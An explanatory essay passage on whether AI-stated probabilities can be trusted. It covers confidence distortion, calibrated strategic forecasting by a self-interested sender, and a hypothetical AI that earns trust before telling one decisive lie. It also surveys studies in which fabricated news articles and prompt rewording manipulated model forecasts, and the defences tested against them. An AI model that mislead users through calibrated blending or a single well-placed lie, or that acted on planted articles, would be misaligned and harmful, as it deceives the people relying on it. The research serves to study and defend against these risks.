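If people make poor use of an accurate confidence figure, a designer could show them a different one. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this with questions such as which period a painting came from. People marked their answer and their confidence on a single slider, saw advice, and could then move the slider. They were told the advice came from an AI system, but it was the average answer of an earlier group. The advice was fairly well calibrated and about 80% accurate. People knew its accuracy, but changed their response only about half the time.

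Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one neural network to predict when people would respond to advice and another to predict how far they would move their answers. They then used these networks to search for the distortion predicted to make people's final answers most accurate. The distortion applies the Platt scaling formula to the confidence in the recommended answer. With both constants set to 1, for example, the system displays 70% as 86%.

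Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that the best way to distort an AI system's stated confidence was to exaggerate it for both right and wrong advice. This improved people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points across four tasks. A further test in Britain found gains of 8.5 points on a task involving paintings and 1.7 points on identifying cities.

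Exaggeration can help people who ignore advice that sounds hesitant. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and follows advice only if it comes with at least 75% confidence. They will ignore a system that is 70% sure and says so. If it claims 80% instead, they will follow it and be right 70% of the time. But an expert who follows the same rule and is right 85% of the time without advice would also drop to 70%. In the experiment, the advice was more accurate than the average participant on every task, and exaggeration helped most where the advice was most accurate.

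In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) distorted the probabilities they showed people to offset people's usual probability weighting. Their system shows an 80% chance as about 90%, and a 10% chance as about 5%. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans.

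Calibrating the system cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of its rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 but had almost no effect on what people did. When Nizri and colleagues also applied the distortion, people's actions followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with calibration alone. People said they trusted the system about the same amount either way. The study doesn't show that following the forecasts more closely led to better decisions about when to cancel.

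This distortion is hard to justify when someone already understands the odds. Suppose the organiser knows what a 10% chance of a storm means and wants insurance because a storm would ruin her. A system that shows her 5% gives her a false belief to override her caution, even though she had no misunderstanding to correct. The distortion is also based on an average for Americans, so it will be wrong for many individuals.

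The benefit may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback on their answers. With feedback, people might learn to undo the exaggeration, as many of Li and Steyvers's participants did with an overconfident AI. Both studies describe the change in confidence with the same kind of formula, so someone who learned to reverse it would read 86% as 70% and go back to ignoring the advice. Someone who discovered the exaggeration might also stop trusting the system's other numbers.

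A marquee company could easily use the same method to manipulate its customers. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the distortion that produced the most accurate answers, but the company could choose the one that produced the most sales. It would need only a record of how customers respond to different chances of rain. The organiser couldn't tell from a single forecast whether the system had exaggerated for her benefit or the company's. One test for manipulation is whether she would still accept the arrangement if she knew about it. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users, and say that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

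Telling people how good the AI is doesn't seem to be enough, because participants in this study and in Caplin and colleagues' study already knew and still underused its advice. A more honest alternative is to account for what the person already thinks. Suppose the AI system gives a 60% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 60 of them. On the 50 days when the organiser also suspects rain, it rains 75% of the time, and on the other 50 it rains 45% of the time. If she gives the system her own view first, it can report 75% or 45% instead of 60%. Both numbers are true, and they are more useful because she should hire the marquee only when the chance is above 70%.

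This method is called multicalibration. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* tested it in the card game described earlier, where the AI was calibrated but its confidence aligned poorly with that of some players. With multicalibration, those players ended up with the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence for this improvement was strong only for rounds in which their first guess was already the best one.

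## Can a well-calibrated AI system still mislead?

Multicalibration makes calibrated forecasts more useful by giving different probabilities to days that used to share one. A sender can also do the reverse, giving the same probability to days with different chances of rain. The forecasts can stay perfectly calibrated while the receiver loses information and acts as the sender wants, even if the receiver reasons perfectly.

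### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can steer a rational person who knows about the attempt. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the results in full.

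Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result and convicts all 60.

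The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs about guilt average 30%, and they do, since she believes 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40. But the investigation doesn't help her, because she makes the right decision in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

This result depends on the prosecutor's duty to report. If he could choose a fair test and then hide or change its results, the judge would have no reason to believe him. An AI system or the company behind it usually has no such duty, but a good track record can serve the same purpose, so even sceptical users can be open to this kind of persuasion.

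### Passing a calibration test

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a sender who gives a daily weather forecast to a receiver who knows nothing about the weather or the sender's methods. The receiver checks whether past forecasts came true at their stated rates. She accepts today's forecast as stated if they did and ignores it if they didn't, in which case the sender loses more than it could gain by cheating.

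In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, it rains on 80% of the days after a wet day and 20% of the days after a dry one. Over ten days, a sender who forecasts 80% and 20% passes the calibration test. A sender who forecasts 100% and 0% fails, because the weather is never that certain. But a sender who gives vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40% also passes. Jain and Perchet proved that when the weather follows stable patterns over time, a sender can pass in the long run with any forecasts that blend the true probabilities, as long as each forecast equals the average true probability of the days on which it is given.

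They also proved that the best payoff a sender can get while passing the test is the full persuasion payoff, which is what the sender would get by committing to a reporting policy in advance, as the prosecutor does. The sender needs the receiver to believe the forecasts in order to steer the receiver, and passing the calibration test makes them believable.

Suppose the concert organiser now puts on 100 concerts, and a marquee costs £600 instead of £700. She still has to refund £1,000 if it rains and she has no marquee, so she hires one when the chance of rain is 60% or more. The true chance is 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. The marquee company gives her the forecasts. It knows the true chance each day and wants her to hire every time.

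If the company is honest, she hires on 50 days. But it can instead say "60%" on all 50 high-risk days and 25 of the low-risk days, and "20%" on the other 25 low-risk days. Of the 75 days given "60%", it rains on 40 high-risk days and 5 low-risk days, which is 45 out of 75, or exactly 60%. It also rains on 5 of the 25 days given "20%". The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but she now hires on 75 days.

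| | Honest forecasts | Blended forecasts | "50%" every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which she hires | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Cost of marquees | £30,000 | £45,000 | £0 |
| Refunds | £10,000 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Her total cost | £40,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The blended forecasts cost her £10,000 more than honest ones would. Like the judge, she does no better than if she had received no useful information. Hiring saves her £200 on average on the high-risk days but wastes £400 on average on the 25 low-risk days, so the total savings and losses cancel out.

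The company can't get her to hire on more than 75 days without failing the test. It rains on half of all days, so the forecasts must average 50%. The lowest honest forecast is 20%, and a mixture of 60%s and 20%s averages 50% only if three-quarters are 60%s. If the company could foresee the weather perfectly, it could say "0%" on some dry days and "60%" on all other days, and she would hire on 83 days. If it knew only that it rains half the time, it would have to say "50%" every day, and she would never hire. A more accurate system can therefore mislead more in this way. Jain and Perchet similarly note that a forecaster who knows nothing can still produce calibrated forecasts, but one with knowledge gains more from forecasting strategically.

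The sender may have a less obvious motive than making a sale. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that wants a reputation for precise forecasts but also wants users to stay on the site, and users stay longer when they are unsure. The true chance that the market will be up is 95% on half the days and 5% on the rest. For some balance of these two motives, the platform does best by forecasting 85% and 15% instead. It forecasts 85% on eight-ninths of the 95% days and one-ninth of the 5% days, and 15% on the other days, so its forecasts are calibrated.

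### Finding what the sender left out

Blending reduces resolution, so the organiser's Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.22. But she sees only the 0.22, and she can't tell from it that anything is wrong. In another town, the true chance of rain might be 60% on three-quarters of days and 20% on the rest. An honest forecaster there would give the same forecasts, see the same outcomes and get the same Brier score. To tell the two forecasters apart, she needs to know how well someone could have forecast the weather in her own town.

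A forecast from another source can provide this benchmark. If a public weather service scores 0.16 on the same days, the marquee company is either less well informed or holding something back. She doesn't need to work out which, because either is a reason to switch. Prediction market prices can serve the same purpose for some political and economic questions. Other forecasters can't provide the benchmark when the AI system is the best-informed one available, because their scores don't show what it could have achieved.

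Payment by results doesn't need a benchmark. Suppose the company must pay the organiser a penalty of £4,000 times the squared error of each forecast. If it says 60% when the true chance is 20%, its expected penalty rises by 0.16 × £4,000, or £640, but it earns only £600 from the hire. Honest forecasting is then the company's most profitable choice in this town, where the true chance is always 80% or 20%. But if the true chance were 50%, saying 60% would add only £40 to the expected penalty, so the company would still gain by exaggerating. A larger penalty would deter more false forecasts, though few users of AI systems could negotiate such a contract. Jain and Perchet leave open which statistical tests would make honest forecasting the sender's best choice.

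### When small errors are allowed

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so any practical test must tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, worked out how a forecaster would use that tolerance to influence the person receiving the forecasts. In their model, the receiver trusts any forecaster whose expected calibration error (ECE) is below a fixed limit. When the forecaster cares only about what the receiver does, the forecasts that serve the forecaster best may be too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom, and are perfectly calibrated in between.

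The marquee company only needs to exaggerate at the top. It can say "60%" on a few more low-risk days, so that it rains on slightly fewer than 60% of the days with that forecast. Each extra 0.01 of permitted ECE adds 2.5 days of hiring:

| ECE allowed | Days with a "60%" forecast | Rain on those days | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 60% | £50,000 |
| 0.02 | 80 | 57.5% | £52,000 |
| 0.05 | 87.5 | 54.3% | £55,000 |
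| 0.10 | 100 | 50% | £60,000 |

Following the forecasts now costs her more than ignoring them, which would have cost £50,000. An ECE of 0.02 would normally count as very good. The reasoning models tested on life expectancy had an average ECE of 0.037, and a marquee company whose forecasts had the same error could get her to hire on 84 days. But the models' errors weren't aimed at anyone's decisions, and an untargeted error of this size would usually do much less harm.

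Feng and Tang point out that ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern of errors, with forecasts that are too extreme at both ends. They suggest their theory may explain this, if a network's training objective corresponds to the sender's goal. The pattern is weak evidence of manipulation, since it also appears in systems that nobody designed to persuade.

A stricter limit on ECE can leave the receiver worse off. Feng and Tang constructed a case with three kinds of event and four possible actions in which the receiver does better when the permitted ECE is 0.05 than when it is zero. With a limit of zero, the sender's best plan is to give two kinds of event the same forecast, so the receiver never learns when her most profitable action is safe. With a limit of 0.05, the sender prefers to give them different forecasts. But if the limit rises even slightly above 0.05, the forecasts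 that the receiver treats as certain become unreliable, and the results for her are disastrous.

A limit on the ECE is also fragile, because *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that tiny changes in the forecasts can make the ECE jump. For example, a forecaster who says 50% every day in a town where it rains half the time has an ECE of zero. If the same forecaster said 50.1% before every wet day and 49.9% before every dry one, the ECE would be almost 0.5, although the forecasts would lead to nearly the same decisions. The paper develops measures that put an upper bound on the harm to anyone who acts on the forecasts and that researchers can estimate from a reasonable number of cases.

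### What decision calibration guarantees

Another approach is to check the forecasts against the decisions they lead to. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for the organiser if they are right on average over all the days on which they lead her to hire, and also over all the days on which they lead her not to. If f is the forecast, y is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and a is either action, the condition is

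average of (y − f) over the days when f leads her to choose a = 0

Suppose the company forecasts a 65% chance of rain on ten days and 95% on another ten, and it rains on 75% of the first group and 85% of the second. Neither forecast is calibrated, but the errors don't affect her, because she hires on all 20 days and the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 80%. The errors would affect someone who hires only when the chance is above 90%, because that person would hire on the ten "95%" days, when it rained 85% of the time. The guarantee therefore applies only to the decisions the forecaster has taken into account.

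Decision calibration is most useful when there are many possible outcomes, such as which of 50 diseases a patient has. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) explain that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, while decision calibration stays practical. They also prove that a receiver who knows only that the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her, and who wants the best possible worst-case result, should act as if the forecasts were true. With a weaker guarantee, she should sometimes act on a more pessimistic probability.

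*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a related guarantee called no swap regret, which means the receiver can't do better on average by consistently replacing one action with another, such as not hiring whenever the forecast leads her to hire. If the forecasts are slightly off, she can gain only a little by swapping.

Decision calibration rules out the company's trick of using up a permitted error. With an ECE of 0.02, the forecast on the days she hires is 60% but it rains on only 57.5% of them, so she would do better by never hiring. It doesn't rule out blending, because the original 60% forecasts are right on average for both of her actions and she gains nothing by swapping them. A forecaster who always gives the base rate also passes, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Decision calibration ensures that acting on the forecasts is no worse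 than ignoring them, but it doesn't require the sender to tell her anything else it knows.

Tang and colleagues designed their algorithm for the sender. It learns from past data which decision-calibrated forecasts would best serve the sender's goals. With one receiver, it does almost as well as a sender who knows all the true probabilities and chooses from the same set of forecasting methods. They have benign uses in mind, such as a power company whose forecasts encourage people to save energy when the grid is under strain, but the marquee company could use the same algorithm.

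### One false forecast in a thousand

So far the sender has misled the receiver a little and often. A sender could also be honest almost all the time and lie only when it matters most. Suppose an AI system has said "90%" 1,000 times, and each of those forecasts was honest. The number that come true will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about one percentage point. Now suppose that one of the 1,000 was a lie and the true chance was 5%. This lowers the expected share that come true by 0.085 points, less than a tenth of the standard error. The system would have to tell about 22 such lies to move the expected share by two standard errors. It could even offset them by calling some near-certain events 90%.

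We can't tell from a system's past forecasts whether its next one is honest. A common worry about advanced AI is that a system could earn trust by being right about many small things and then use that trust to pass off one large falsehood. For example, a minister who has followed a system's advice successfully for two years may believe it when it gives a 90% chance that a rival country is about to attack. A better record makes the minister more likely to act on the forecast without checking it.

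Keeping a separate record for important forecasts helps only a little, because there are fewer of them. If an honest system makes ten high-stakes forecasts at 90%, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more of the predicted events won't happen. The penalty in the organiser's contract is also limited, because a squared error can't exceed 1. A maximum penalty of £4,000 won't deter a sender who stands to gain £1 million from one lie.

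Repeated lies are easier to catch, but not if the receiver looks only at the whole record. Suppose the company has honestly said "80%" on 100 days, and it rained on 80 of them. It then starts saying "80%" on days when the true chance is 20%. If the organiser hires as long as it has rained on at least 60% of all the days with this forecast, the company can expect about 50 more sales before the average falls below that threshold. If she looked only at the five most recent forecasts, she would probably see rain on at most one day. With an honest forecaster, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

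Jain and Perchet proved that a sender can sometimes profit from this kind of delay. They considered receivers who respond to each message with whatever action has worked best after that message so far, as many standard learning algorithms do. In their example, the sender uses two messages honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps their meanings. The receiver adjusts slowly, so the sender earns about 27% more than the most it could earn from a receiver who uses a calibration test. Learning from results in this way therefore isn't necessarily safer than checking calibration.

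The comparison with a scheming adviser has limits. Human advisers can also build trust and then abuse it, and governments manage this risk by asking for evidence, consulting several advisers and requiring more than one person to approve drastic action. These checks can work against a single lie because they don't depend on the adviser's average accuracy. They would work less well if the other advisers and the evidence all came from the same AI system.

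### Competing forecasters

Consulting several AI systems could help even if none of them is trustworthy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which wants good treatment for the patient but also favours one drug company's products. If every relevant company has a system that favours it, the biases cancel out on average. More generally, the paper proves that if some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's own, competition can serve her about as well as a single system that fully shares her goals. In one version, the user tests every system and then picks the best, so a system that withholds useful information risks losing her to a rival.

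The condition fails if all the available forecasts come from marquee companies, because every sender then wants the organiser to hire, and no weighted average of their goals will match hers. The proof also assumes that the systems don't collude. Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by giving a language model 100 variations of a prompt about ethical judgements or films. A weighted combination of the answers matched the target much better than any single variation did. This suggests that random differences between systems can average out, but a bias shared by the whole industry would remain.

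*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users and finds that competition can force providers to reveal everything they know, even when each user gets private, personalised advice. Private offers were a problem for the insurance customer because rivals didn't know they could win her business. This result is more hopeful because the providers compete for each user.

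Without competition, the user may gain little. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider a user who has to answer several yes/no questions and an AI system that knows the answers but wants her to say yes as often as possible. Suppose there are ten unrelated questions and each has a 30% chance of being a yes. She gets seven right on average by always saying no. If the system reveals information in whatever way gets the most yeses, she still gets seven right on average, for the same reason that the judge learned nothing useful from the prosecutor. If the questions are related, she may do better, but Yachbes and Tardos proved that she can't get more than 8.5 right on average in this case, whereas she would get all ten right with an honest system.

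The organiser can also combine forecasts from forecasters who each hide something. Suppose a second forecaster, also calibrated, says "80%" on half of the high-risk days and "40%" on all the others. When the marquee company says 60%, she knows that the chance of rain is 80% if the second forecaster says 80%, and 50% if the second forecaster says 40%. She should therefore hire only on the 25 days when the second forecaster says 80%, which reduces her total cost from £50,000 to £45,000 and recovers half of what the company's blending cost her.

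In this example, she can work out the 50% knowing only that both forecasters are calibrated and how often each pair of forecasts occurs. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) explains that this isn't possible in general, because the same calibrated forecasts can fit several different chances for a given pair. In those cases, she would have to record what happened after each pair of forecasts, or choose a rule that works reasonably well whichever chance is the true one.

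### Does the AI system have a goal of its own?

All these models assume a sender who wants something other than to inform the receiver. They show what such a sender could achieve, not that any particular AI system is one. The marquee company's motive is obvious, and the experiments with secret goals showed that chatbots can pursue the aims their operators give them. To establish that a general-purpose chatbot is such a sender, someone would have to show that it withholds information and that doing so serves a goal. Vague forecasts alone aren't enough evidence, since a system may say 60% too often only because it can't tell the days apart.

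A system could also distort its advice to please the user. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user expects the tilt and can correct for it, just as the organiser learned to read 90% as 60%. But the user still learns less, because the adviser's answers also become less sensitive to the facts. A naive user takes the adviser's agreement as evidence, so her political preferences start to distort her factual beliefs.

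In this model, people who already know more get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion does the most harm when what a person wants to be true differs from what they believe. Someone who hopes a policy works but suspects it doesn't is therefore at greater risk than someone who hopes it works and is already convinced that it does. In the usual idea of an echo chamber, by contrast, people are misled most when their beliefs and preferences agree.

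Egorov and Sonin also show how to test a real system for this, even when nobody can change the facts or knows the true answer. A researcher could ask the same question many times, separately varying what the user claims to want and to believe. The researcher could then estimate how strongly the system responds to the facts from how its answers change.

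## Can outsiders make an AI system report a wrong probability?

An AI system designed only to be accurate can still mislead its users if somebody tampers with what it reads. Outsiders can target the confidence that a model states in an answer or the probability that a forecasting system gives to an event. Researchers have lowered stated confidence by changing a few words of the prompt. In forecasting experiments on models from 2026, reading a single fabricated news article was enough, on most topics, to reverse at least three-quarters of the forecasts that disagreed with it.

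### Lowering a model's stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that models stated in their answers to medical and general questions. Their program, which needed no access to the models' internals, tried small changes to the wording and kept those that reduced stated confidence.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered models' stated confidence on 29% of questions. The average drop was 18.5 points on those questions and 5.8 points across all questions. The synonyms also changed 22% of the answers that had been right and 35% of those that had been wrong. A stronger attack added a string of specially chosen words to the model's instructions. It lowered average stated confidence by 29.5 points in the worst case, but its average effect was 10.3 points on a small Llama 3 model and 1.6 points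 on GPT-3.5.

Stated confidence was otherwise hard to move. Attacks designed to cause wrong answers reduced it by 5% at most, and deleting most of the words in a question changed it by less than 15 points. A model given so little of the question should be much less sure of its answer, so the small change isn't reassuring. Telling the models to change how confident they were had a very large effect, so the company that runs a chatbot can alter its stated confidence far more easily than an outsider can.

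Obadinma and Zhu also tested three kinds of defence, including automatically paraphrasing the prompt. These did little to stop the attacks, and paraphrasing sometimes changed stated confidence a lot when there was no attack.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Research from 2026 has looked at related problems. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence stayed fairly stable under ordinary rewording that was not designed as an attack. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged the answers of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with replies such as "Are you sure?" Some models abandoned correct answers and others held firm, but these challenges came from the user, not from an outsider.

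Confidence measures that read a model's internal signals instead of its words can also be manipulated. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, small changes to an image could corrupt the internal measure of confidence without changing the answer. On one model, resolution fell to 0.08, where 0.5 is chance, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. Few outsiders could do this, because the attack requires access to the model's internals and doesn't carry over to other models. But training confidence measures to resist the attack made them less informative.

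### Making a model sure of a wrong answer

Obadinma and Zhu only tried to reduce a model's confidence. Someone spreading a false claim would rather have the model repeat it and sound sure, and planted text can make it do both.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available and the model could keep searching, but the models in the study rarely searched further and stayed highly confident when they were wrong. Shah and Ozgur say that results from people who did the task confirm that the available evidence was sufficient.

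The false article can work even if the true ones are still there. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading text raised models' confidence even when it was only part of the text they were given.

In these tests, a careful reader could have found the right answer in other articles. Forecasting is harder to protect, because no article contains the answer yet.

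### Fabricated news and small forecasting models

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) simulated an attacker who can publish news articles but can't see or change the forecasting system. The researchers took 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and built three forecasters from small open models. The forecasters searched an archive of 17.4 million real articles, to which the researchers had added fabricated ones.

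Of the forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the attacker's goal, 56% crossed to the attacker's side after one fabricated article was added. With five fabricated articles, 74% crossed, and with ten, 89% did. Some forecasts would have crossed anyway, since 12% did when the same forecaster was run again and 30% did when five balanced articles were added.

One AI forecaster raised its probability that the football club Nice would win the French league from 25% to 85% after it was given five fabricated articles, while the market price implied 1%. For the most accurate of the three forecasters, five fabricated articles per question raised the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.18 to 0.37. Even without the articles, all three were less accurate than someone who gave every event the base rate of 15%, which would have scored 0.127.

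The average shift was about 21 points whether the articles named a major news agency or an obscure website as their publisher.

Lu and Zhang also found that a better-calibrated forecaster was easier to manipulate. They compared two versions of the same model, one that kept up to ten articles per question and one that kept at most five and applied a stricter test of relevance. The stricter version had a lower expected calibration error (0.242 against 0.343). But five fabricated articles meant to raise its forecasts moved them by 22 points, compared with 18 for the other version, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles.

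This happened because the filter checked articles for relevance, not truth. The fabricated articles were written to fit the question, so they scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, while real articles averaged 3.4. On average, fabricated articles made up 3.7 of the 5 articles in the stricter version and 4.1 of the 10 in the other. The stricter version also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Those instructions included being sceptical of reports from a single source, which evidently didn't protect it.

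### Larger models and leading systems

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five larger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also rebuilt two leading ForecastBench systems, xAI's Grok system and the AIA Forecaster, from published descriptions. Stadie had helped to develop the AIA Forecaster. They wrote one fabricated article for each of 183 questions about share prices and 308 questions from prediction markets and similar sources.

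When placed among the five passages that a model read, the article reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had disagreed with it and 74% of the others. Sports forecasts were reversed least often, at 51%. Running the system again with no new article reversed 17% of the share-price forecasts. A genuine news article in the same position changed 22% of share-price decisions, compared with 64% for a fabricated one, so the effect didn't come merely from adding a document.

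An attacker can't normally choose what a system reads, so Zhang and Stadie also put the article in a news archive and let each system search for itself. The last four columns show the share of opposing forecasts that reversed:

| System | Runs in which it found the article | Share prices | Sports | Politics | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17–33% | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
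| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 88–98% | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 83–97% | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

The two rebuilt systems found the article far more often because they have several agents searching from different angles. This thorough search helps them forecast well, but it also exposes them to planted news. Each agent read about 22 passages instead of five, which weakened the article's influence but didn't remove it.

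The share-price column exaggerates the effect of the attack. Many of the share-price forecasts were close to zero, so chance could easily reverse them. Even when the simplest system hadn't found the article, about 20% of its share-price forecasts reversed, compared with only 5% of its forecasts on the other topics.

The archives held 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so a planted article might be harder to find on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles from a much larger archive.

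### Was it a mistake to believe the article?

A good forecaster should change their mind when important news arrives. Suppose a system gives a rail strike a 20% chance and then finds a report that pay talks have collapsed. If genuine reports like this appear before 60% of strikes, but only 3% of the time when no strike follows, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose someone plants such a report 30% of the time, whether or not a strike is coming. The report then appears before 72% of strikes and 32% of the time when there is no strike, so the chance of a strike given the report is only about 36%. How much a forecaster should raise its estimate depends on how often people plant such reports, and a forecaster that ignores this possibility will raise it much too far.

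In Zhang and Stadie's study, the models' written explanations questioned whether the event was real only 4% to 6% of the time. When the researchers asked about each article separately, the models labelled 98% of the fabricated articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check events that happened after their training. When told that exactly one of five articles was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time.

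The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a model that reviews the agents' forecasts and can replace their average. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor flagged that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But it can override the agents only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction supported by the fabricated article.

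### Two fabricated articles that disagree

An attacker might want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 share-price questions by giving the models two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. Two equally convincing reports should roughly cancel out, but the models usually favored one over the other.

Without the articles, 68% of forecasts were of price moves too small to act on. With both articles, that share fell to 31%, and the typical predicted move was almost twice as large. Forecasts matched the direction of the attacker's original article 44% of the time, down from 86% when the models read it alone. Although 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, none expressed uncertainty about the direction.

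Averaging the agents' forecasts helped somewhat. In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, some agents chose one side and some the other, so 61% of the final forecasts were too small to act on. That was still below the 76% recorded without fabricated articles.

### Why a good record may not reveal the attack

Zhang and Stadie found that the attack barely changed average accuracy on share prices. Forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the fabricated article and 52% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the average hides two large changes:

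| Questions | Right without the article | Right with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

The attacker didn't know what would happen and guessed right about half the time. The forecasts followed those guesses, so they were right about as often as before the attack. Anyone who traded on the forecasts would have bet the way the attacker chose.

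This result depends on the forecasts being no better than a coin toss before the attack. Suppose a system picks the right side on 80% of yes/no questions, and an attacker targets every question with an article that argues for the right side half the time. If each article reverses three-quarters of the forecasts that oppose it, the system's accuracy falls to about 58%, which its users would soon notice. Brier scores did get much worse in most of Lu and Zhang's tests. But when the articles pushed forecasts towards "no", scores improved slightly for both versions of their main model, because 85% of the events didn't happen and the forecasts had been too high.

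An attack on a single question, like a single lie, would be hard to detect even in a skilled system's record. The false forecast of 85% for Nice would add only 0.0013 to its average Brier score over 500 questions.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

Lu and Zhang tried accepting articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers in their archive. This stopped articles from unknown websites without making ordinary forecasts worse. But it works only if the system can verify who published an article, which it can't do from the name on the page alone.

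The researchers also tried making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. This improved ordinary forecasts, cutting the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, and reduced the effect of one fabricated article to the level of chance. With five fabricated articles, 52% of the targeted forecasts still crossed 50%, because most of the separate forecasts then relied on a fabrication. A filter for text that looked machine-written removed every fabricated article at first, but failed after the researchers slightly changed how they produced the articles.

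Zhang and Stadie tested two similar defences on share-price questions. In one, the model dropped any passage it classified as fabricated. This reduced reversals from 74% to 23%, but it also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles with fresh news. In the other, the system split the archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median, so one article could affect only one of the eight forecasts. This reduced reversals from 82% to 14%.

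Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy when there was no attack, although these forecasts were not very accurate to begin with. The drawback was that both defences changed more decisions than simply running the system again did. Filtering changed 27% of decisions, compared with 18% for a rerun, and splitting the archive changed 21%, compared with 9%. Splitting also reduced the response to genuine fresh news by about a third.

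Easy changes to the attack defeated each defence on its own. The two defences together withstood four altered articles, but sixteen altered articles reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, about twice the rate from chance alone. The 18% figure is uncertain because the test covered only 42 questions. Using both defences took 48 model calls per forecast instead of one and discarded 39% of the genuine passages.

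A system that searches the open web can't split the web into parts, so it can only use the filter. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports, which would use the doubts that the AIA supervisor already records. Nobody has measured the drawbacks, which could include a slower response to real news that one outlet reports first.

### Planted news aimed at people

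People act on planted news too. Zhang and Stadie cite a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, filed in the US securities regulator's public database in May 2015. Avon's shares rose 20%. In September 2021, a fake press release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

The two studies of forecasting systems didn't give people the same fabricated articles, so they don't show whether people or AI systems are easier to fool. But an attack on a forecasting system may be harder to notice. When a false story moves a public price, the company it describes is likely to deny it, as Walmart did. An article aimed at a forecasting system might change only the probability a customer sees, and the company might never hear of it. If many people rely on the same system, one article could mislead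 them all.

Both teams worked with private archives and put no false news on the web. There seems to be no public record of a fabricated-news attack on a live forecasting system. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary wrong forecast.

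## When should an AI probability be trusted in a high-stakes decision?

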